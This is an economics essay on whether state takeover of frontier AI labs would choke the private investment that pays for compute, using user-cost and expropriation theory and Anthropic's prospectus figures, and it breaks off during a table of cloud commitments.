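# Would nationalizing AI labs choke the private investment that pays for compute growth?

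## How frontier compute is paid for, and what a state takeover could mean

Nationalization means the state takes ownership and control of a company. Since 2024, people including a senator, a former OpenAI employee and a national-security journalist have proposed some version of it for America's frontier labs. These are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some proponents want public control of a technology they consider dangerous, while others mainly want the public to share in the profits.

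AI labs depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips housed by the tens of thousands in data centers. Training uses compute to build a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it over weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, uses compute to run the finished model whenever a customer asks it a question, and this earns the revenue. Much the same chips can do both, so a lab that stopped serving customers could train a bigger model. A government that held several labs could also combine their chips. But private money paid for those chips, and so far the plan is for private money to pay for their successors.

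### Following a dollar down the chain

When a law firm pays a lab one dollar to use its model, the lab spends some of it on staff and a great deal on compute, which it mostly rents from a hyperscaler under a cloud contract that may run for years. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud and data-center companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, though Meta builds mainly for itself). The hyperscaler uses the rent to pay for electricity and upkeep, and to gradually earn back what it spent on the building, power equipment and chips. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. Much of it goes to a chip company, most often Nvidia, which designs the chips and pays a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to make them.

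Google is a partial exception. Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler and trains largely on chips that Google designs, so advertising revenue can fund its training runs without a cloud contract with an outside lab.

Money passes from customers to the lab, then to the hyperscaler, Nvidia and TSMC, but these companies commit to spending in roughly the opposite order. A chip factory takes years to build, so TSMC has to commit money before Nvidia's orders are firm. Nvidia orders wafers before the data centers are ready, and the hyperscaler builds before the lab has found all the customers it hopes for. Each company is betting on future demand from its own customers. A takeover announced tomorrow would therefore leave installed chips in place. It would affect investment through orders not yet placed, which would change how much compute arrives a few years later.

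One way to manage these bets is a take-or-pay contract, which obliges the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. A hyperscaler with such a contract from a lab can build with more confidence and can show the contract to its lenders. But the contract protects the hyperscaler only as far as the lab can pay. A takeover would change who is responsible for paying, which could make payment more or less certain. The US Treasury is a far safer debtor than a loss-making start-up, but a government can also rewrite the terms or cancel in ways that a start-up cannot.

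AI labs' revenue does not yet cover their costs. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. That is an operating loss of about $7 billion in three months. Some of the cost was probably not cash, since labs pay staff partly in shares, so the shortfall that investors had to cover may have been smaller. It was still large, and equity covered much of it. OpenAI closed a record funding round in March, with MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, as one of the lead investors.

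Equity investors buy a share of whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. They will accept losses now if they expect large profits later. According to PitchBook, a financial data firm cited in the same article, OpenAI would need $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capex) by 2030 to justify its $852 billion valuation. On its first-quarter numbers, it was heading for a loss of $10 billion to $30 billion in that year. An investor at that price is paying almost entirely for profits several years off, and a takeover would put those profits in doubt.

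Hyperscalers and data center developers, rather than the labs, take on most of the debt. A hyperscaler first pays for capex from its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before capex. When capex outgrows what the company is willing to take from that source, it sells bonds or leases data centers from developers who have borrowed to build them, often from private credit (investment funds and insurers that lend in place of banks or public bond markets). A lender gets back only its principal and interest, however well the lab does, so it thinks mainly about the bad outcomes. Under a takeover, equity investors would want to know what happened to the upside, while lenders would want to know who now pays the rent and how much the collateral would sell for.

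### Five forms of state involvement

People use "nationalization" for very different arrangements. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes as forms of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That usage reflects a real trend, but it groups together measures that affect different parts of how compute is funded. Narrower terms are more useful for judging the effect on private investment.

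| Form | What the state does | Links it touches first |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Holds some shares, without control | The lab's equity |
| Takeover with products kept | Owns and runs the lab, which goes on selling | The lab's equity; the cloud contract, which gets a new tenant |
| Takeover with products ended | Owns the lab and turns its compute to training or state uses | Customer revenue and equity, both of which stop; the cloud contract, which public money must now pay |
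| Takeover including data centers | Owns the lab and the buildings and chips it runs on | Hyperscaler capex and its lenders, and through them chip orders |
| State direction without ownership | Leaves the shares alone and gives orders about sales, releases or priorities | Whichever link the order names, often customer revenue |

Even a minority government stake may or may not bring a company new money. In 2025 the US government paid Intel $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company. OpenAI's talks concerned a gift of shares, which would dilute the existing owners and bring the lab no cash.

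Because labs rent their chips, a state that seized a lab would get its staff, models and leases but would still owe the hyperscaler for the chips. Shutting down the lab's products would free the chips that run them for training. This would be the largest immediate gain in training compute, but it would also end all customer revenue. Seizing the data centers as well would remove the rent bill, but it would also take property from the companies whose capital spending pays for the next generation of chips.

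State direction is the only form of government control that has already interrupted a lab's sales. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it described as about 90 minutes' warning. On June 30 the company announced that it had clearance to restore access (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). The order interrupted sales of those models for two and a half weeks without any change in the company's ownership.

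### The proposals and where they stand

The Trump administration opposes nationalizing the frontier labs but is open to taking stakes in them. On September 28, 2026, TIME asked President Trump whether he would nationalize the labs, and he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also connected his dislike of AI regulation with investment, warning that regulators "can put you out of business" and speaking of trillions of dollars of investment coming into the country (TIME, 2026).

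OpenAI itself proposed the stake under discussion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), carrying a Financial Times report, described the talks as "conceptual" and said a deal might need an act of Congress. At the March valuation, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. It was unclear whether other labs would join, and Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

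Trump has since shown interest in the chip maker Nvidia, telling CNBC on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The count of 41 comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One of its analysts pointed out that the administration had acquired the stakes without congressional approval, and he expects the Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027 to investigate them.

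Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would levy a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in shares. A seven-member commission would hold the shares in a public fund and vote them "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary obtained by AP (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, and he would pay out 5% of it a year, or a little over $1,000 per person. The state would have half the votes and seats on every board, which is much closer to a takeover in which the companies keep selling their products than to a minority stake.

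The details matter more for compute than the headline percentage does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a hostile account, but one that works from the bill's text, lists several:

- The tax would reach companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million in fields connected with data centers, computing infrastructure or AI services, Nvidia and Dell among them.
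- Companies would have to spin off their AI businesses, which could not share financing with non-AI companies.
- The government could also tax shares issued later, so that its half stayed a half.

A ban on shared financing would stop a hyperscaler from paying for AI with its advertising, retail or software income. The rule on later shares would make every new equity round more expensive. Suppose the state owns half of a lab. For every new share the lab sells to outside investors, it must give the state one free share to keep the state's stake at half. If the new investors pay a fair price, the existing private owners lose 50 cents to the state for each dollar the lab raises.

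Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing "even if there is a bust in the bubble", which is right in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for its shares. Reason objected that the $7 trillion rests on current valuations, which the bill itself would probably depress. This seems to me the stronger point, because buyers set those valuations assuming they would own the profits.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. It will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January. Trump has ruled out nationalization, and a new bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

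Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to popularize the idea of a government project with a widely read 2024 essay. According to Faster, Please's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, he expected that as AI neared superintelligence, Washington would bring the labs and leading cloud providers into a consortium for national-security reasons, with voluntary membership but under government direction. The effect on investors would depend heavily on whether membership was really voluntary. Owners who could negotiate terms might avoid losses. If they would be forced to join anyway, investors would probably price the plan much like a takeover that included data centers. The newsletter considers the scenario not very likely, though likelier than Sanders's bill.

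During a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, Altman said it had long seemed to him that building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) might be better as a government project. He added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. The remark was an aside, and the plan he has taken to Washington is the 5% stake.

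The most confiscatory proposal is also the most recent, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman published in the online outlet Zeteo on October 30. Some readers took it as a call for a bailout, so he reposted it three days later as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), with a preface saying that the owners "should get nothing". He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. This lets the government direct companies' work, but Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman's proposal has no bill behind it, but it sets the low end of the range for what investors might recover at zero.

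The best-known opponents of nationalization argue mainly that it would harm competition and liberty. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both outright ownership ("hard" nationalization) and equity stakes and profit-sharing ("soft" nationalization). In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, a job that markets do better by trial and error. He prefers broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation.

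David Sacks, formerly the White House AI and crypto czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, conceded in June that he could see why Sanders's plan resonated. But he fears a government that uses AI for censorship and surveillance, which he called a "CCP-style social credit system" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*). By November he was predicting a federal department that must approve frontier models before release, which would stop short of ownership. Senators of both parties were already negotiating a bill to let the government block models it considers unsafe, subject to appeal in the federal courts, according to Reuters reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. State direction therefore looks the nearest of the five forms to becoming law, and a blocked release delays revenue at the top of the chain.

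### A one-time gain against a change in growth

Neither Thierer's argument nor Sacks's settles whether a takeover would leave the country with more or less compute for its largest training runs. That depends on the size of two effects. Combining the labs' chips would give a pooling gain, a one-time increase in the largest possible training run. Losing private investment would slow the growth of compute, and the resulting shortfall would widen every year.

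Call the pooling gain *m*, so that *m* = 3 means a run three times as large. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of compute without a takeover and *g′* the rate after one, both as continuously compounded rates. Let *d* be the delay, in years, before the change in investment reaches the data centers, since chips already on order would presumably still arrive. If *g′* is lower than *g*, the pooled project loses its lead after

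*t* = *d* + ln(*m*) / (*g* − *g′*) years.

To use invented numbers, if pooling gives a threefold gain in compute and annual growth falls from tripling to doubling after a one-year delay, the lead lasts about 3.7 years. If growth falls only to 2.7-fold a year, the lead lasts more than eleven years. A severe loss of investment could therefore be acceptable to someone who expects the decisive training runs within two years, but not to someone who expects a ten-year contest.

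The rate *g′* includes public money. If the government spent as much as private investors withdrew, or more, growth could stay the same or rise, and the pooled project would never fall behind. The result therefore depends on how much private capital would leave under each form of takeover and how much of it Congress would replace each year.

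## What economic theory says about investing under threat of takeover

Investors respond to a takeover before it happens. If they think the state may seize a lab or a data center, they build less, ask for a higher return or put their money elsewhere. Companies that the state leaves alone after a first takeover face the same choice, and their decisions help set the growth rate *g′*.

### The yearly cost of holding an asset

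Suppose an investor buys a dollar's worth of chips and rents them out. The dollar could have earned a return *r* in something equally risky, so the chips must earn at least that. They also lose a fraction *δ* of their value each year as they age and better ones arrive. The state adds a further cost. Let *h* be the takeover hazard, the probability that investors put on a takeover in a given year, and let *ρ* be the recovery share, the fraction of the asset's value that the owner gets back. With probability *h* the owner loses the fraction 1 − *ρ*, so the expected loss is *h*(1 − *ρ*) a year. The total yearly cost, which economists call the user cost, is

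*c* = *r* + *δ* + *h*(1 − *ρ*).

If the rent, after power and upkeep, is less than *c*, the investor should put the dollar elsewhere. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson derived the version without takeover risk in 1967. They started from the idea that an asset's price should equal the present value of its future rents, as the encyclopedia entry *User Cost* explains. The simple sum is exact if a takeover can come at any moment and the rates compound continuously. If it could come only on the last day of the year, the owner would lose chips that had already depreciated, so the last term would be a little smaller.

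Bond pricing uses the same term. Duffie (1998), in *Defaultable Term Structure Models with Fractional Recovery of Par*, treats default as an event that arrives at some rate, so the chance of default in the next short interval is roughly that rate times the interval's length. He cites an earlier result with Singleton that an investor can value a risky bond by discounting its payments at the safe interest rate plus the expected rate of loss from default. If the event is a takeover rather than a default, the expected rate of loss is *h*(1 − *ρ*).

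The probability in that result is the one implied by market prices, which can exceed the true probability because investors pay extra to avoid losses in bad times. The result also treats recovery as a fraction of market value, which suits a shareholder. Duffie's paper uses a fraction of the loan's face value, which is closer to a lender's legal claim. A lender whose $100 loan trades at $70 would gain from a takeover that paid 90% of face value, even if shareholders lost most of what they had. The recovery share can therefore differ between investors in the same takeover, depending on contracts and courts.

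### Chips, buildings and shares

If investors require a 10% return, face a 10% yearly risk of takeover and would recover half of an asset's value, the threat adds 5 percentage points to the yearly cost of any asset. That cost rises from 30% to 35% of the asset's value for chips that lose 20% of their value a year, and from 14% to 19% for a building that loses 4%.

How much less people would build depends on the elasticity, the percentage fall in the capital they want for each 1% rise in its cost. If the elasticity is *η*, desired capital is multiplied by (old cost / new cost) to the power *η*. A standard textbook production function implies an elasticity of 1, and estimates from past tax changes mostly lie between 0.5 and 1. In *Firm Investment and the User Cost of Capital*, Hartley, Hassett and Rauh (2025) found a much higher investment elasticity of 2.11 for American firms after the 2017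 tax reform, about three times what the Congressional Budget Office assumes. Their figure covers the years just after the reform, when firms may have been catching up to a new target for their capital, so the long-run response could be smaller.

| Asset | Cost without threat | Cost with threat | Fall in desired capital, *η* = 0.5 | *η* = 1 | *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30% | 35% | 7% | 14% | 27% |
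| Building | 14% | 19% | 14% | 26% | 46% |

The threat adds 5 points to both, which raises the cost of the chips by a sixth and the cost of the building by more than a third. The owner of the building is exposed to the threat for longer. At 20% a year, chips lose half their value in about three years, and the chance of a takeover in that time is about 28%. The building takes about 17 years to lose half its value, and the chance of a takeover over those years is 83%.

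Chips need a building and a power supply, though, so investment in chips and buildings falls together. If a data center's value were 70% chips and 30% building, its yearly cost would rise from 25.2% to 30.2% of its value, and desired capacity would fall by about 17% at an elasticity of 1. Outside developers and their lenders also often pay for the buildings, so the investors most worried about a takeover may be the ones funding something every data center needs.

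Shares in a lab are even more exposed. A claim on profits ten years away loses about 39% of its value under the same threat, because the 5-point charge compounds for a decade. That matters to labs that sell shares to pay for compute. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national dependence on frontier AI, notes that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. If investors valued a lab 39% lower and it sold the same fraction of itself, a $65 billion round would raise about $39 billion.

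State direction can also raise the cost without a transfer of ownership. The order that stopped Anthropic's sales of two models in June lasted 18 days. If a similar order came every year and the chips earned nothing while it lasted, their owner would lose 5% of the year's rent. Chips that normally need to earn 30% a year to cover their cost would then have to earn at a yearly rate of about 31.6% while running. A yearly takeover risk of about 3%, with half the value recovered, would have about the same effect.

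A 10% annual risk of takeover is severe by historical standards. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites Stephen Kobrin's count of at least 1,535 foreign firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Those firms held 4.4% of the foreign-owned capital there, or about a quarter of a percent a year. By another estimate, in which Cuba accounts for most of the total, governments took nearly 20% of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, or a little over 1% a year. These rates are for foreign firms spread over many countries, so they are a loose guide to the risk for a handful of American labs that Congress could take over together in one act.

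### A lower level or slower growth

A constant hazard makes the capital stock smaller but does not slow its growth for long. Write desired compute as

*K* = *A* × *c*^(−*η*),

where *A* stands for demand, meaning everything that customers' willingness to pay adds up to. The growth rate of *K* is the growth rate of *A* minus *η* times the growth rate of *c*. A hazard that stays at 10% leaves *c* at 35% for chips. Since *c* is no longer growing, compute grows at the same pace as demand, from a starting point 14% lower.

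If compute would otherwise triple every year, a 14% shortfall is a delay of about seven weeks, and the building's 26% shortfall is a delay of a little over three months. Because the percentage shortfall stays constant, the growth rates *g* and *g′* in the pooling arithmetic are equal. A pooled project that starts with three times the compute therefore keeps a lead of about 2.6 times permanently, after the 14% shortfall. A constant hazard of takeover is not enough on its own to show that the threat would ruin AI investment.

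A rising hazard of takeover slows growth. If *h* climbs from zero to 10% over five years, the yearly cost of chips grows by about 3% a year. At an elasticity of 1, compute then grows 2.9-fold a year instead of tripling. Tripling resumes when the hazard stops rising.

Slower growth in *A* does far more damage. If the state ended a lab's products, or if private customers left because they distrusted a state supplier, the income that justifies the next data center would stop growing or vanish. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, there would be 87% less of it after five years, compared with 14% less under the constant hazard. Whether a takeover keeps or ends the products therefore matters more than the size of the investors' risk premium, at least with numbers like these.

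The formula also assumes that a company can always raise money at its required return, so it leaves out one way that *h* could affect growth. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that the labs are commercially fragile because their investment runs far ahead of their earnings, and that a large change in their perceived value could put some of them out of business. Other companies would probably buy a failing lab, it argues, but the lab's costs and pace of progress would then change. If that is right, a hazard that should in theory set a lab back seven weeks could do lasting harm to one that needs a new funding round every year. The formula would fit a hyperscaler that pays for chips out of operating cash flow much better.

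### Why a promise to leave investors alone is hard to believe

So far *h* and *ρ* have been fixed, but in practice the state chooses them. Before a data center is built, the government gains from promising not to take it over, but once it is running, the government can gain by breaking that promise. Investors expect this, so they discount the promise. Economists call this the commitment problem.

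In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described one version of this problem as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A multinational company deciding where to open a mine can choose another country, so the host country offers good terms. Once the company has sunk its money, it cannot move the mine, local people learn the business, and the host begins to think it is paying too much. The host then raises taxes and sometimes expropriates the mine.

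The theory fitted oil and copper in the 1970s much better than it fitted manufacturing. Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, especially in high-technology industries. Eden and colleagues explain that a government stays dependent on a company that keeps supplying new technology. The Mexican government's bargaining power over foreign carmakers was strongest when they arrived and weakened once local suppliers relied on them.

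A frontier AI lab resembles a high-technology manufacturer because a seized model or chip loses value quickly unless someone keeps improving it, and because researchers can resign. A data center with its own power supply is more like a mine. American labs also lack the protection that multinationals got from the threat of retaliation by their home governments, since their own home government is the one that might take them over. Wealthy democracies do change terms after companies have invested. Thomas and Worrall point out that Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

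Companies can protect themselves by investing in stages, so that the government always has something to lose. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When the company resumed work, it went ahead in six stages. A data center developer could do the same, but it would have to build more slowly than the engineering allows.

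Thomas and Worrall (1994) modeled this conflict formally in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Each period a company decides how much to invest. Chance then determines whether output is high or low, and the government either takes its agreed payment or keeps the entire output. If it keeps everything, the company never invests again. No court can enforce the agreement, so the government honors it only if the agreed payment plus the present value of future payments is worth at least as much as the output it could seize today.

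In theory, investment starts below the efficient level because the government would be too tempted to seize a large project. Investment then rises in steps and never falls. If the government is indifferent to risk, it receives nothing until investment is about to reach its peak, since the prospect of later payments discourages it from seizing the project.

In one of their examples, good and bad periods are equally likely, and bad periods produce no output. If both sides value a dollar next period at 87.5 cents today, the formulas give a first investment of about 26% of the efficient level. Investment rises to about 43% after one good period and 70% after two, and reaches the efficient level after three. If both sides value next period's dollar at 62.5 cents, investment starts at about 10% of the efficient level and never exceeds 83%.

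The model's result depends on how much the government cares about future investment. An official who expects a decisive AI system within two years has little reason to protect investment in 2035, and investors who know he expects this should heavily discount his promises. A government that expects a long contest has much more to lose by deterring investment. The one-time tax in Senator Sanders's bill has the same credibility problem. A levy on existing shares would not change the return on new ones if investors believed it would never recur, but they would have to trust every later Congress not to repeat it.

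The penalty in the model may be too harsh, because investors who swear never to return after a seizure would often do better to return, and the government knows it. Thomas and Worrall consider this problem. In a simplified example without uncertainty, full investment is possible when both sides value next period's dollar at 50 cents or more. If investors can threaten to stay away only when they would actually do so, the threshold rises to about 71 cents.

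The government in this model is also most tempted to seize when output is high, which suggests that labs face the greatest danger when they succeed. Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, study the same kind of contract but worry about the opposite case, in which a government gains most from expropriating when the economy is doing badly. They also find that agreements hold better when foreign investment is large. Both dangers seem real to me for AI, because a government might take over a lab whose models had become powerful or one that had run out of money.

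Schnitzer adds in *Expropriation and Control Rights* that the risk of gradual expropriation does not necessarily lead to underinvestment. The investor invests too little if its alternatives are too weak, but too much if they are too strong.

### How full compensation can cause over-investment

Full compensation, a recovery share of 1, removes the threat of takeover from the cost formula, but it is not always efficient. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed in *The Taking of Land* that when the government's decision to take land does not depend on what the owner has done with it, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not.

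A valley that the state may flood for a reservoir illustrates the logic. A house there would cost $100,000 to build and be worth $120,000, but it would have a 50% chance of being flooded. Its expected value to society is $60,000, so nobody should build it. An owner who expects no compensation won't build it, but one promised full compensation will, because he gets $120,000 whether or not the valley floods.

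A takeover of a data center leaves the chips running, whereas a flood destroys the house, and this difference changes how much compensation is efficient. Let *σ* be the share of an asset's value that survives in the state's hands. Society's expected loss from a takeover is *h*(1 − *σ*) and the owner's is *h*(1 − *ρ*), where *h* is the takeover risk and *ρ* is the share of value the owner recovers. The owner has the right incentive to invest when the two losses are equal, so the efficient recovery share is *σ*. For chips that go straight into a national training run, *σ* may be close to 1, and paying the owner nothing would cause serious under-investment. For a consumer app that the state would shut down, *σ* is close to zero, and a promise to pay its full value would encourage labs to invest too much in it.

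Blume and colleagues also found that when owners can influence whether the government takes their property, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient, because investors will make choices meant to influence that decision. A lab that wanted the state to buy it out might try to look indispensable to national defense, and one that feared seizure might keep its best systems small or abroad.

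Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disagrees with the over-investment result. In his model, landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule is, but they also authorize how much land the government acquires. That is a reasonable assumption for a town deciding on a park but a poor one for a few AI companies with large foreign shareholders, who would have little say in a takeover and would pay only a small part of the taxes that funded it.

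### Would a generous buyout raise investment?

Some of these results support the hopeful view that the prospect of a buyout should make investors build more if they expect a good price. In the formula, a 10% hazard with a recovery share of 1.2 lowers the yearly cost by 2 points. The cost of chips falls from 30% to 28%, which raises desired capital by 7% at an elasticity of 1. For buildings, the increase is 17%.

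Lenders are the most likely to respond this way, since a state that took over a lab and honored its contracts would be a better debtor than the lab. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that if the industry seems too important to fail, firms will expect the government to rescue them after a catastrophe and will take less care beforehand, a related effect it calls charity hazard. It also finds that government help after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill was quite limited, so firms that expect a rescue could be mistaken.

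Shareholders are harder to satisfy, because the state would probably want the labs that succeed. Suppose a $100 investment has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1,200 and otherwise becomes worthless. Its expected value is $120, so investors will fund it. If the state nationalizes half of the successes and pays $300 for each, three times the original investment, the expected value drops to $75 and investors won't fund it. Compensation well above the original investment can still be too low, because the gains from the few successes have to cover the losses from all the failures.

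Investors also have reason to doubt the price, since the state sets it after they have spent the money. The Constitution's requirement of just compensation limits how low the price can go, but it doesn't guarantee a premium. A generous price also leaves less money for compute. A full buyout of OpenAI at its March valuation would pay shareholders $852 billion, none of which would buy new chips unless they reinvested it in chips. The reply therefore works best for investment made before a takeover and least well for investment made after.

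### Does a state investor need a return?

Another reply is that private investors' fears stop mattering once the state does the investing. A government can borrow more cheaply than a lab and cannot expropriate itself, so *h* falls to zero. If its cost of money is 4%, chips cost 24% a year instead of 30%, and buildings 8% instead of 14%. At an elasticity of 1, the state would want 25% more chips and 75% more buildings than private owners under no threat. This would be a strong argument for public ownership if the figures could be taken at face value.

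Part of the gap between the government's borrowing rate and the return private investors require does not reflect a real saving. Investors lend to the US government at low rates because taxpayers stand behind the debt, but that backing does not make AI chips a safer investment. If the chips prove to be worth little, taxpayers bear the loss instead of shareholders. National accounts set the net return on government capital even lower, at zero, but this is a bookkeeping convention that does not measure what the money could have earned elsewhere. A government may still have a good reason to accept a lower return, for instance if it values national security benefits that no customer would pay for.

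Even an investor that wanted no return would have to cover depreciation. A fleet of chips worth $100 billion that loses 20% a year needs $20 billion of new chips annually to keep its value. A private owner pays for these out of rent. A state that had discontinued the products would have to ask Congress for the money every year, and Congress does not buy more whenever the cost falls. The formula gives the amount worth buying, but the amount the state buys would depend on appropriations.

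The commitment problem would also affect a state lab's suppliers. The lab would still depend on private companies for chips, power plants and often buildings, and those companies would want a return. A supplier that builds a factory to last twenty years has to allow for the chance that a later Congress will cancel the program, or that a sole buyer will press for lower prices once the factory is built. The same formula applies, with *h* as the yearly probability of cancellation and *ρ* as what the factory would be worth to anyone else, but it now covers long-lived assets, where each point of risk does the most harm.

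## What the AI labs' own accounts show

Because losing customers does more damage than a higher risk premium, the harm from a takeover depends largely on how much of a lab's compute its customers pay for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough to work out its own share, mainly in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results, and amended it again on November 10, shortly before the share sale.

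### Revenue, costs and a return to loss

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | −1.3 |

The nine-month totals come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and the first-quarter figures are those totals minus the later quarters. The compute column covers both training and serving. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim figures have not yet been audited.

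Anthropic's third-quarter loss had two main causes. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and it recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. Revenue was still growing, and by the end of October it had reached an annual rate of about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

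Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding in 2021 and still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, so it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations, although NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* notes that the company attributed part of this to the timing of receipts and payments. Customers were therefore already covering roughly what Anthropic spent, including on training, and most of the investors' money was held in reserve for compute that had not yet arrived.

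OpenAI's position looked weaker than Anthropic's, at least early in the year. It spent $2.22 for every dollar of its reported $5.7 billion in first-quarter revenue, against about $1.35 at Anthropic. OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from press reports. It has not published a prospectus that would show its compute bill, because it filed for a share sale confidentially and has put off the listing until next year. Its operating costs that quarter totaled about $12.7 billion, so the compute it charged against revenue could not have exceeded that. If compute made up 53% of costs, as at Anthropic, the bill was about $6.7 billion, but OpenAI's mix of costs may be quite different.

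### Why the $80.7 billion loss was mostly an accounting charge

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $0.7 billion. Convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the difference.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can swap the loan for shares that are now worth $300. The company records the debt at its current value, so the debt on its books rises to $300 and it reports a $200 loss, even though it has paid nothing. When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the investor gets the shares. The existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company, which is a real cost to them, but it arises because the company became more valuable.

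Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* lists similar charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A further $10.4 billion of this year's losses came mainly from accounting for financing agreements with business partners.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to what a takeover threat would do to the company. If investors feared a takeover and marked down Anthropic's value, any notes still unconverted would also lose value, and the company would record a gain on them, which would reduce its net loss. Operating results and cash are much better measures of whether it can pay for compute.

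### From $450 billion to $900 billion of commitments

The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and described most of them as noncancelable. Other tallies that circulated within a few weeks reached about $800 billion, but they include chips that Anthropic leases or expects to buy outside its cloud contracts. Both totals are reasonable readings of the October documents.

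Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* covers the contracts one by one, so the two totals can be compared.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | In the $450 billion? | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 114.5 | Yes | No, unless Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110 | Yes | No, unless Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | Yes | No, unless Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
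| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Yes | Only in limited cases; pays only for what arrives |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Yes | Either side can end 34.9 of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Probably | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About 161.2 | No | No, except on default |
| Google and others (later chips) | 125–150, estimated | No | Not stated |
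| AMD | More than 20, expected | No | No, but there is no fixed sum |

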